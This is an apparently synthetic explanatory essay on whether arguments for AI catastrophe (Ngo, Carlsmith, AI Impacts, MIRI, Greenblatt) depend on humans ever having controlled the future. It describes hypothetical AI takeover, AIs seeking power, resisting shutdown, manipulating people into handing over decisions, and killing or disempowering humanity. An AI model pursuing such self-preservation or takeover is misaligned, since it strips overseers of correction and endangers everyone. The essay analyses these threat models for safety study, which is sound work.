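# Whether arguments for AI catastrophe need human control of the future, or only human survival and interests

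## The loss-of-control argument and the objection that humans never had control

Many researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) which outperforms people at most intellectual work could be catastrophic for humanity, but they disagree about what the catastrophe would be. In some accounts everyone dies. In others people survive, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems rather than humans decide what happens next. This harm is usually called "losing control of the future", and the phrase has spread well beyond specialist papers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote that letter in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, and report that the plausibility of AI escaping human control remains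 highly contested.

Most of that dispute concerns whether AI could take control away from people. A smaller group of critics argues that humanity never controlled its future, so it has no control to lose. If they are right, some arguments for AI catastrophe may fail outright, while others may survive if the harm is restated in terms of human lives, welfare or resources.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of the value the future could have held. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in the version that the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) quotes, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of "its potential for desirable future development". This definition doesn't mention control, but some others do. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*,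 Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from irreversible civilisational collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. They add that this could happen to a population that stays alive and materially prosperous. Much of the dispute is about whether such a population has suffered a catastrophe, and why.

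### Ngo's second-species argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave one of the most careful statements of the loss-of-control argument. He starts from a comparison between species. Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other animal because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If people build AIs that are better at exactly those things, and the AIs do not want to obey, then humanity drops to being the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broad cognitive skills rather than one narrow talent) defends four premises:

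1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals, in that the AIs will aim at outcomes people do not want, at the expense of outcomes people do want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to the AIs "gaining control of humanity's future".

For the second premise, Ngo argued that many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and that the goals an AI learns will sometimes generalise to a larger scope. For the third, he argued that human desires are complex and that existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want. For the fourth, he cited the AIs' superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination, but said the outcome depends on how fast AI develops,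 how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them, and how well humans cooperate. He was most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third and the second, assuming in each case that the earlier premises hold. He also conceded that his reasoning about AI goals may rely too heavily on a human model of motivation.

Ngo describes his scenarios as AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. None of the four premises involves human deaths. Once in control, the AIs might kill people, keep them in comfort or ignore them, and Ngo's argument doesn't depend on which. He considers the result terrible because humanity would no longer be able to create a worthwhile future.

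Katja Grace and two co-authors make the step from lost control to a bad future an explicit premise in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In the argument, AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions. People hand most decisions over to them, the systems gain others through manipulation, and humans thereby lose control of the future. A separate premise is that the future will be bad according to human values if humans do not control it. Only this premise connects the loss of control to harm. Grace and her co-authors record a counterargument to the earlier steps, that people do not generally become disempowered by owning software far superior to them. This is a reason to doubt that control would pass to AI systems, but it does not address the assumption that humans have control now.

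### Steering and operator control

In this literature, "control" has two meanings. *Steering* means that humans deliberately choose civilisation's long-run course, and that the course they choose largely comes about. *Operator control* is the ability of an AI system's developers or users to direct, correct or stop it. The objection that humans never had control concerns only steering.

Suppose a woman has an AI assistant answer her email. She has operator control because she can rewrite its drafts, tell it to stop, or delete it. Now suppose hundreds of millions of people do the same, each for sensible reasons, until most correspondence is between assistants, and offices, courts and friendships have changed as a result. Every user kept operator control throughout, but nobody steered the overall change. Conversely, if an assistant ignores her instructions and sends an embarrassing message,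 she has lost operator control of it, but civilisation carries on as before.

When people write about AI and "loss of control", they mostly mean operator control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even extensive discussions seldom define control, and that writers often assume losing control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world, without a concrete account of how. The paper defines control broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person, a company or the whole of humanity can have it, at different levels and to different degrees. On that definition, someone who reliably cooks dinner has some control. Steering is a far more demanding case, in which the goal is the direction of civilisation. In Ngo's fourth premise, the AIs gain steering, partly through the failure of operator control.

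### The objection

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that humans ever had control of the future to lose. Looking back ten thousand years, he suggests that no one decided that settled farming would displace hunting and gathering, that complex states would arise, that slavery would become common, that disease would increase, or that hierarchies and divisions between the sexes would become more rigid. He thinks the transition to the modern world was no more deliberate, and that hardly anyone understood it as it happened. He concludes that no generation can choose the future as long as there are strong competitive pressures or substantial random drift. He allows that some individuals and groups, such as the early Christians, had a lasting influence.

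The spread of farming, as Guive Assadi describes it in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, shows how competition can produce changes that people tend to attribute to choice. Agriculture yielded more food per area of land than foraging did, so farming societies could support larger populations, and they tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Foragers moved away, died, or took up farming themselves, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. The early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the foragers they replaced. Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if they could have been offered the choice, but Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the globe. The geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it was not a mistake because no one chose it.

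Edward A. Lee, an engineer with forty years of experience in software design, reaches the same conclusion. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee (2021) begins by asking who "we" are. If the word means all 7.8 billion people alive when he wrote, he finds it absurd to think that they collectively control anything. If it means the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors of Wall Street or the politicians, then the loss is theirs and not humanity's. He next asks what "control" means. Steering a car along a road network is different from steering it while the map changes with every turn the driver takes, and he thinks technology is like the second case.

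For most of his career, Lee believed that the things he designed were the product of his own decisions, a belief he now calls "digital creationism". He now sees software engineers as agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. He argues that the languages, libraries and tools they inherit shape a program more than their intentions do, and that whether it spreads depends on the culture that receives it. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that fishermen copy the boats that come back, while bad boats sink before anyone can copy them, so the sea fashions the boats. Technology also changes people, as when Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook. Lee answers his title question with "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have", because he thinks technology and people coevolve with neither in charge.

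Put as an argument, the never-in-control objection runs as follows.

1. Nobody can lose what they never had.
2. Humanity has never had steering.
3. So AI cannot cause humanity to lose steering.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is close to true by the definition of "lose", so the objection depends on the second. That premise allows that individuals shape events and that parliaments pass laws which work, so long as nobody has chosen civilisation's long-run course and then largely got it. If the second premise is true, the objection defeats any argument whose only reported harm is the loss of steering. It partly applies to Sienicki and Sienicki, because they write of *restoring* influence over the long-term course, which assumes that people once had it. But "meaningful influence" is less than steering, so people could have had it without ever having steered.

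### What the objection leaves standing

If humanity does not steer its future, an asteroid that killed everyone on Earth could not take that steering away, but it would still be a catastrophe. The same is true of every harm other than the loss of steering, such as death, pain, poverty, or losing a say in one's own affairs. The objection also doesn't rule out operator control, since developers can and do correct and shut down AI systems, and they could lose that ability. Even Lee thinks people have a weaker kind of influence. In his view, they can nudge the joint evolution of technology and culture through incentives, penalties and education, as gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. Presumably they could lose that influence too.

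Garfinkel thinks the outcome of an AI revolution could be much worse by present values than the turn to farming was by the values of hunter-gatherers, and he did not offer his point as reassurance. He objects that people confuse whether the outcome will be worse with whether they will have less freedom to choose it. He proposed other ways to word the worry, in terms of power over one's own life, dissatisfaction and a missed opportunity.

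Whether something counts as a loss also depends on the baseline it is compared with. For an AI takeover, the baseline might be the world today, the future that would have come without advanced AI, or the best future people could have had with it. Lee and Garfinkel mostly compare takeover with the past and present, and find that humans do not steer the future either before or after it.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) argues that even without AI, "our default future was never going to be aligned". "Alignment" ordinarily means agreement between an AI's goals and those of people, but Hanson applies the word to people's descendants. Human cultures are very malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in about a century. People's descendants would then soon hold values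 that people today would not share.

Hanson takes this as a reason to fear AI less. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that human values would drift until the future was worthless by present standards, but he replies that anyone who cares whether the future has value should then want more control over it. He feels uneasy about that conclusion, since it means trying to shape the values of people not yet born. Still, it shows that the historical claim provides little comfort, because a bad outcome is still bad even if it was coming anyway.

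### Granting the history

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend an extreme version of the claim that humans never controlled the course of history. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley rather than to a ship's captain, and they cite inventions that different people made at the same time. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Their company, Mechanize, exists to automate the economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have an interest in presenting automation as inevitable. Their claim is also stronger than the never-in-control objection needs. The objection requires only that nobody chose the future, which could still have gone many different ways by accident, but they argue that it could have gone only one way.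 Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that total technological determinism is false and that people can favour some technologies over others, which addresses the stronger claim directly but the weaker one only indirectly.

Assadi gives better evidence against the weaker claim. Political constitutions and many features of the world's religions go back to particular decisions and have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at what he takes to be an economic cost. But he suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. People now live far enough above subsistence to indulge their preferences, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate the preferences that put them at a disadvantage, but either condition could end. He leaves open whether humanity will choose its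 future.

The case for AI catastrophe need not depend on whether humans have ever had control. An argument does not depend on that history if it still shows a catastrophe on the assumption that humans control nothing now and never have. To test an argument, one has to find the premise that relies on control, replace it with one about a harm people could suffer without ever having had control, check that the rest of the argument supports the new premise, and then raise the objection again.

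In Ngo's argument, for instance, one might replace "the AIs gain control of humanity's future" with "the AIs kill everyone". The objection that humans never had control does not apply to the new version, because people can lose their lives whether or not humans control the future. But Ngo's four premises do not establish that AIs would kill everyone. AIs with the power to do so might have no reason to, so anyone who makes the substitution has to supply a reason.

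## Finding the premises that rely on control

A reader can find where an argument for AI catastrophe relies on control by writing out its premises and marking every word that refers to control, including "power", "influence", "decisions" and "disempowerment". The reader can then note whether each marked word refers to a cause of the harm, an intermediate state that leads to the harm, or the harm itself.

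Suppose mutineers seize the weapons on a ship, the captain loses command, and the ship sinks, drowning everyone aboard. In one account, the mutineers' power is a cause, the captain's loss of command is an intermediate step, and the drownings are the harm. A second account ends earlier and treats the loss of command itself as the harm. Now suppose a historian discovers that the captain had never really commanded the ship, because the crew ignored orders and the ship drifted with the current. The second account no longer contains a harm, but the first still does, because everyone drowned.

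Like the historian's discovery, the never-in-control objection removes the harm from an argument only if the harm is the loss of control itself. If losing control is instead a cause of the harm or a step toward it, one can usually reword the premise to describe what AI systems do ("AI systems make most decisions") rather than what humans lose, and the harm at the end of the argument remains.

### Three arguments, premise by premise

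The table below applies this procedure to three published arguments. Two are familiar: the second-species argument from *AGI safety from first principles*, and the argument from inferiority that Grace and her co-authors wrote for AI Impacts. The third, from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

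The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power today, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they plan with a fairly accurate understanding of what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, including money and computing hardware.

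| Argument | Premise | Word for control | What the word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | 1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans | None | |
| | 2. The AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals | None | |
| | 3. Their goals will conflict with human goals | None | |
| | 4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future | "Control" | The harm itself, since no premise follows |
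| Carlsmith | 1. It will become possible and affordable to build the systems described above (65%) | "Power", in the description of the systems | A cause |
| | 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%) | None | |
| | 3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%) | "Power" | A cause |
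| | 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%) | "Power" | A cause |
| | 5. This power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%) | "Disempower" | An intermediate state |
| | 6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%) | "Disempowerment" | An intermediate state, which the premise connects to the harm |
| AI Impacts | 1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions | "Decisions" | A cause |
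| | 2. People will hand most decisions to AI systems | "Decisions" | A cause |
| | 3. AI systems will take other decisions through manipulation | "Decisions" | A cause |
| | 4. Humans will lose control of the future | "Control" | An intermediate state |
| | 5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad by human values | "Control" | An intermediate state, which the premise connects to the harm |

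Ngo's fourth premise is about control, where the other two arguments have a premise about harm, because his argument stops one step earlier.

### The step from "no control" to "bad"

Each of these arguments needs a premise that connects humans' lack of control to something bad. Ngo left his unstated, and a reader can supply it in two ways. The first uses his third premise, under which the AIs aim at outcomes that people do not want. If those AIs control the future, they will largely bring about those outcomes, and the future will be much worse by human standards. This version requires that AIs can steer the future, but not that humans ever could. The second uses Ngo's remark that humanity might lose the ability to create a worthwhile future, and treats that loss as bad in itself. If having that ability means being able to steer the future, the objection that humans were never in control defeats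 this version. So whether the objection works against Ngo depends on which premise the reader supplies.

The argument from the AIs' goals also has a weakness, because those goals alone may not determine the outcome. Garfinkel blamed competition and random drift for people's failure to choose their future, and the same pressures could act on AIs. A large population of AIs with different goals, each forced to keep up with the others, might end up in a future that none of them aimed at, as the early farmers did. The argument is stronger if a single AI, or a group that coordinates well, ends up in charge, and Ngo did cite superior coordination as one way AIs could gain control.

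Carlsmith's argument does not require a single dominant AI. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans, even though no one human or human institution rules the world. Chimpanzees presumably never controlled their long-run future even before humans existed, so a species can be disempowered in this relative sense without ever having controlled its future.

Carlsmith's sixth premise links a loss of human control to existential catastrophe, which he understands as a drastic loss of value in the courses along which human civilisation could realistically develop. He takes this idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and admits that it is hard to make precise. If humanity's potential is the best future still open to it, a takeover might not reduce that potential at all, because the AI systems could in principle choose a wonderful future. If its potential is instead the value one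 should expect the future to have, then bad news alone, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than people thought, could be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves the definition open and invites readers to use their own.

Carlsmith gives the sixth premise 95%, but says he has not thought about it very much. The main reason to doubt it is optimism about what AI systems would do with the future. He rejects one basis for this optimism, the idea that all sufficiently intelligent agents come to share the same objectives because those objectives are objectively right, on the grounds that an AI built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents converge on cooperation, and mentions that the AIs might be happy or share some human values.

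The probabilities show how much Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe depends on the sixth premise, the bridge from disempowerment to catastrophe. The probabilities of the first five premises multiply to about 5.4%, the implied chance that AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone by 2070 in the way he describes. The sixth lowers this to about 5.1%. Someone who put the sixth premise at 50% would get 2.7% for catastrophe without changing their estimate of disempowerment. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. He also warned against relying on the numbers, since low and high guesses for the premises gave him totals from about 0.1% to 40%.

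The premise that links disempowerment to catastrophe can be easy to overlook. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter version of the argument with three premises, the last of which is that misaligned systems will "disempower humans at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". He gives that premise 20%, but the figure doesn't show how much of the doubt is about disempowerment and how much is about whether it would be a catastrophe. A premise in which one thing "constitutes" or "amounts to" another is worth splitting in two. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits Carlsmith's argument into the claim that power-seeking will lead to permanent disempowerment and the claim that permanent disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

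Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also separates the two, and lists three reasons for denying that the disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The world may be no better for containing happy people who would otherwise never have existed, humanity's descendants might suffer, or the beings that replaced humans might be wiser and more numerous. All three reasons are about a future without humans, but a disempowered population may still be alive. Carlsmith's term covers both outcomes, since the methods he lists for AIs range from exterminating people to selling them valuable goods and services. Explaining why it would be bad if everyone died takes one premise, and explaining why it would be bad if people lived on without power takes another, so a reader could accept the first and reject the second.

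The bridge in the argument from inferiority is the broadest of the three, because it implies that any future humans do not control is bad. AI Impacts offers little direct support for it but quotes an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company. He has to hire an adult to run it until he grows up, but he cannot tell which of the many applicants would look after his interests and which merely interview well. A dishonest manager could ruin him even though he has never run the company himself. The analogy therefore supports a narrower bridge, that it is bad for people if their affairs pass to someone who does not have their interests at heart.

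The case would be different if the manager were honest. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to a paper on how humans might gradually hand their decisions to AI, objects to treating this handover as bad in itself. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI that shared their goals could do better in all three respects, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. This argument is compatible with Cotra's narrower point.

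Other arguments locate the harm in something other than the loss of control. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ask why it would be catastrophic if AI systems acquired power. They answer that the systems might come into conflict with people over resources and influence, and might disempower people to stop them interfering and seize things that people rely on. Power is a cause of harm in this argument, so the never-in-control objection seems not to apply. But near the start of the paper they define catastrophic risk to include threats to human "existence, autonomy or potential", so a loss of autonomy could be a catastrophe by itself. Anyone marking up an argument should therefore mark its definitions as well as its premises.

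### Power-to, power-over and disempowerment

"Disempowerment" can itself mean several things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from a distinction between two notions of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. *Power-over* is the ability to get someone else to do things they would not otherwise do. A hermit with a good workshop has plenty of power-to and no power-over. Bales then describes three forms that human disempowerment could take:

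- **Domination** means being subject to another's illegitimate power. The word "illegitimate" matters, because a good basketball coach also has power over the players, deciding how they train and where they play, but has it with their consent and uses it for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives. They may be unable to get food and shelter, form relationships or do anything they find meaningful.
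- **Disenfranchisement** means that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. It rules out influence through a democratic vote, through the whims of a single human dictator, and through any other process in which humans play a central part.

Of these, the objection that humans were never in control could apply only to disenfranchisement, since people can starve or live under a tyrant whether or not humans ever chose civilisation's course. Even there, the objection is weaker than it looks, because Bales describes the loss as one of whatever influence humans would *otherwise* have had, and influence is much less than steering. He compares a takeover with the future without one, so he does not need to show that people had much influence in the past. He mostly sets aside whether any of the three forms is bad, but notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from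 the loss of democratic control.

The distinction between power-to and power-over also exposes a flaw in one argument that humans will probably lose power. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, and that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. The second step is true of power-over, since nobody can dominate without a victim, but false of power-to. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. Yet the usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is about power-to: certain subgoals, such as acquiring money or staying switched on, help with a wide variety of final goals, so AIs with very different goals may all pursue them. The conclusion does not follow, because "power" means power-to in the first step and power-over in the second.

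The mathematics of power-seeking shows the gap clearly. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved several theorems about when an agent that maximises reward will tend to gain power. Thorstad sets out their definition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation and R(s) is the reward it gets there. V\*(s) is the total reward it could collect from that point on by acting optimally, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. E takes the average over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current reward, and the fraction at the front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent has power in this sense if it is well placed to achieve whatever goals it might have, and the formula has no term for anyone else's power.

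Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options tend to give an agent more power. Suppose an agent can enter a room with many options, enter a room with fewer, or shut itself down permanently. Among the ways of rearranging the rewards across the possible outcomes, at least as many favour the first room over the second as the reverse, and at least as many favour either room over shutdown as the reverse. This is a reason to think that many agents would avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but the theorems do not establish that. Thorstad notes that the results are equally compatible with an agent that wants to be best placed to benefit humanity or save the whales. The theorems' definition of power matches none of Bales's three forms of disempowerment.

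Bales thinks there are better routes from AI power to human disempowerment. AIs might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from getting in the way. The AIs would have to be strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that human labour is useless to them and human resistance harmless. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and accepts that it may not exist. The route also works best if AIs gain more from force than from trade, and he doubts that they always would. Countries often find it cheaper to buy what they want than to fight for it, and an AI that attacked people might face retaliation from them and from AI systems still on the human side.

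Alternatively, AIs might damage people's power-to as they gain or use their own, for instance by taking resources that people need. An AI could do this without needing or fearing humans, so this possibility does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. Whether the damage is large depends on how far the AI's goals extend. A trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, always has a use for more resources, whereas one that aims to give sound advice on a single trade within the next minute does not. Bales finds the case for disempowerment relatively strong if AIs are far more capable than people and have unlimited goals, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

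### The zero-steering test

An argument can rely on human control without mentioning it explicitly. The *zero-steering test* checks for this by assuming that humans steer nothing, before or after advanced AI, and asking whether the argument still implies a loss. If it does, the never-in-control objection cannot defeat it, because the test already assumes that humans were never in control.

Take two imaginary worlds. All the numbers are invented.

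| | Before advanced AI | After advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **World A** | | |
| Human steering | None | None |
| Chance that humanity survives the century | 99% | 80% |
| Welfare of people who survive | Good | Good |
| **World B** | | |
| Human steering | Some | None |
| Chance that humanity survives the century | 99% | 99% |
| Welfare of people who survive | Good | Good |

In World A, the chance that everyone dies rises from 1% to 20%. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths rise by 1.52 billion. Steering is zero in both columns, so it contributes nothing to the loss.

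In World B, nobody is more likely to die and nobody is worse off. The only loss is in the row for steering, and changing "some" to "none" there, as the test requires, makes the two columns identical. World B could still be harmful, since steering may be valuable in its own right, or humanity may have lost the chance to acquire it. But anyone who calls World B a catastrophe has to defend a claim about steering, which isn't necessary for World A. Bales describes a scenario much like World B, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He counts humanity as largely disenfranchised there, but leaves open whether that is bad.

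The test removes only steering, so engineers can still switch off a faulty machine and governments can still order an evacuation. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a companion to the argument from inferiority, AI makes events move too fast for people to exert meaningful control, and "control" includes ordinary safety work such as noticing problems early and responding before they grow. People could do this work without ever having steered civilisation, and losing the ability to do it might well lower their chance of survival, as in World A. The argument's last premise is the broader claim that the future is likely to be bad if humans are not continually involved in choosing it. Grace and her co-authors record the counterargument that it is unclear that intentional steering plays a large role in whether civilisations survive. If that is right, the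 loss of steering would not by itself make people less safe, but slower reactions to accidents still could.

Carlsmith's argument passes the test if its sixth premise is true for some reason other than the loss of steering. One such reason is that AIs with bad goals could make the future much less valuable, even if competition and chance would otherwise have shaped it. But some of his support for the premise fails the test. He wants humanity to have time to mature and then choose wisely among the paths open to it, and a critic who thinks humanity cannot choose its path will not accept this as a reason. This is so even though Carlsmith does not rest his case on any deep human right to power over AI systems, and allows that sharing power with them may ultimately be the right path. Ngo's argument passes with the bridge that relies on the AIs' goals, but not with the one that relies on humanity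 losing the ability to create a worthwhile future.

The argument from inferiority fails as written, even though the loss of control is not itself the harm in it. If the future is bad whenever humans do not control it, and humans do not control it with or without AI, then the future is bad either way and AI makes no difference. A critic can add that humans did not control the past either, so unless the present is also bad by human values, a lack of control is not enough to make an outcome bad. The story of the mutiny has the same problem. If the captain never commanded the ship, the loss of command cannot explain why it sank, and the story needs another cause, such as a fire that the mutineers lit. In the argument from inferiority, the other cause could be that the AI systems making most of the decisions have goals that people do not share. But none of the argument's five premises mentions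 the systems' goals, so anyone who repairs it this way has to add and defend a premise like Ngo's third.

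## Rewriting the harm as death or extinction

A survival version of the second-species argument, one that ends in people dying, can keep Ngo's first three premises about highly intelligent AIs whose large-scale goals conflict with human ones. It then continues:

4. The AIs will become able to kill most or all people, and people will be unable to stop them.
5. The AIs will have reason to kill people, or to do things that kill people as a side effect, and no strong enough reason to spare them.
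6. So most or all people will die.

The fourth premise replaces Ngo's claim that the AIs gain control of humanity's future. It is less demanding, since an AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus and then break down without ever steering the future. The fifth premise adds a reason for the AIs to kill people, which the third does not provide. An AI that wanted to keep all humans as well-fed pets would have goals that conflict with theirs, but no reason to kill them.

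Anyone who uses this version also has to choose whether the harm is the death of most people or of everyone. If nine people in ten died, it would be the worst disaster in history, but the survivors might rebuild, in which case it would not be an existential catastrophe. Estimates for the two outcomes can differ greatly.

### Why powerful AIs might kill people

The best-known case for the fifth premise is *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They mean the title literally. Soares told the writer Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is "literally everybody on the planet dying".

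MIRI's *The Problem* argues in steps close to Ngo's. It says that AI progress will not stop at the human level. A system that can complete long and difficult tasks has to pursue its targets persistently, as the chess program Stockfish does, and it will treat people who interfere as obstacles. Developers cannot reliably choose those targets, because they train AI systems without understanding what the training produces. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but humans ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which often no longer goes with good nutrition. MIRI expects AIs to acquire similarly unpredictable substitutes for what their developers wanted.

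MIRI then gives three reasons why an ASI with such goals would kill people:

- **Resource extraction.** Air, water, sunlight, food and human bodies are all matter or energy that an ASI could use for something else.
- **Competition for control.** People could threaten an ASI, if only by building a second one with different goals, so it has a reason to eliminate them if it can do so easily.
- **Infrastructure proliferation.** An ASI that builds self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste products and heat, even if it is too powerful to regard humans as a threat.

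None of these reasons requires the AI to hate people. MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without thinking. In the second reason, "control" describes what the AI wants and why it would attack. The AI would have reason to remove even people who had never steered civilisation, because they could still build a rival AI. In AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that its operators lose control of it, and the harm comes afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares call the killing of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right" in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement.

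In another part of the supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would live well under an AI only if it cared about people themselves. They are responding to the hope that an AI would keep humans for the sake of something else it likes, such as art or truth. Their example is an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into more symmetrical things. Even if it liked human symmetry in particular, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources, much as egg producers keep chickens.

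MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. A reader can hold all of these serious doubts without any view on whether humans have steered history.

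### The cost of keeping people alive

Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of this picture but thinks extinction is far from certain even if AIs take over. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would, in expectation, kill about 50% of the people alive at the time. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

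His definitions affect both numbers. He does not count it as a takeover if the AIs gain power through deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. "Extinction" means the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. "Death" includes some fates that leave a body alive, such as an AI rewiring someone's brain without consent until they are effectively a different person. It excludes people who agree to have their minds copied into computers.

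Greenblatt identifies three ways a takeover could kill people. The AIs might kill people to take power or keep it, and earlier failed attempts might also cause many deaths. The AIs' industry might kill people as it expands, for instance by boiling the oceans or dismantling the biosphere for materials. Or the AIs might want to kill people, or to alter them in ways that amount to death, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in the AIs' training.

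| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | People expected to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AIs that want to kill or drastically alter people | 8% | 4% | No separate estimate |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not caused extinction | No separate estimate | 5% | 25% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly 25 percentage points, bringing expected deaths to about half of humanity.

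Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk in the table, and Greenblatt agrees with MIRI that it would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive at all to prevent it. He disagrees with MIRI about how small a motive would be enough. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that can spread beyond Earth has resources to use for billions of years. As a rough illustration, one month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. Greenblatt estimates that sparing humanity would probably use well under one billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach. He thinks even preserving the Earth's environment would probably use less than a billionth, while keeping people only as digital minds might use a trillionth.

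An AI might have a small motive to keep people alive because it cares slightly about them, or because someone else with power does and would compensate it. Greenblatt has in mind aliens the AI might meet later, and also "acausal" trade, in which an AI acts on what it expects distant parties would do in return, although it can never communicate with them. He puts the probability that AIs have at least a small motive of this kind at about 85%.

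A small motive might still not save anyone. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that any that paused to protect people would fall behind. Or the AI might never get round to protecting people, as human organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities. Greenblatt puts the chance of some such failure at around 20%, which leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises the odds of survival, because some AIs might care a good deal about people and others might not want to expand quickly, and arrives at the 25% chance of mass death from industry.

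A small motive to spare people does little to counter the other two causes. If an AI can take over only by killing most people, it will not give up the takeover to spare people it values at a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs might kill more people during a takeover than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to take over without killing people.

### Replies that make survival less likely

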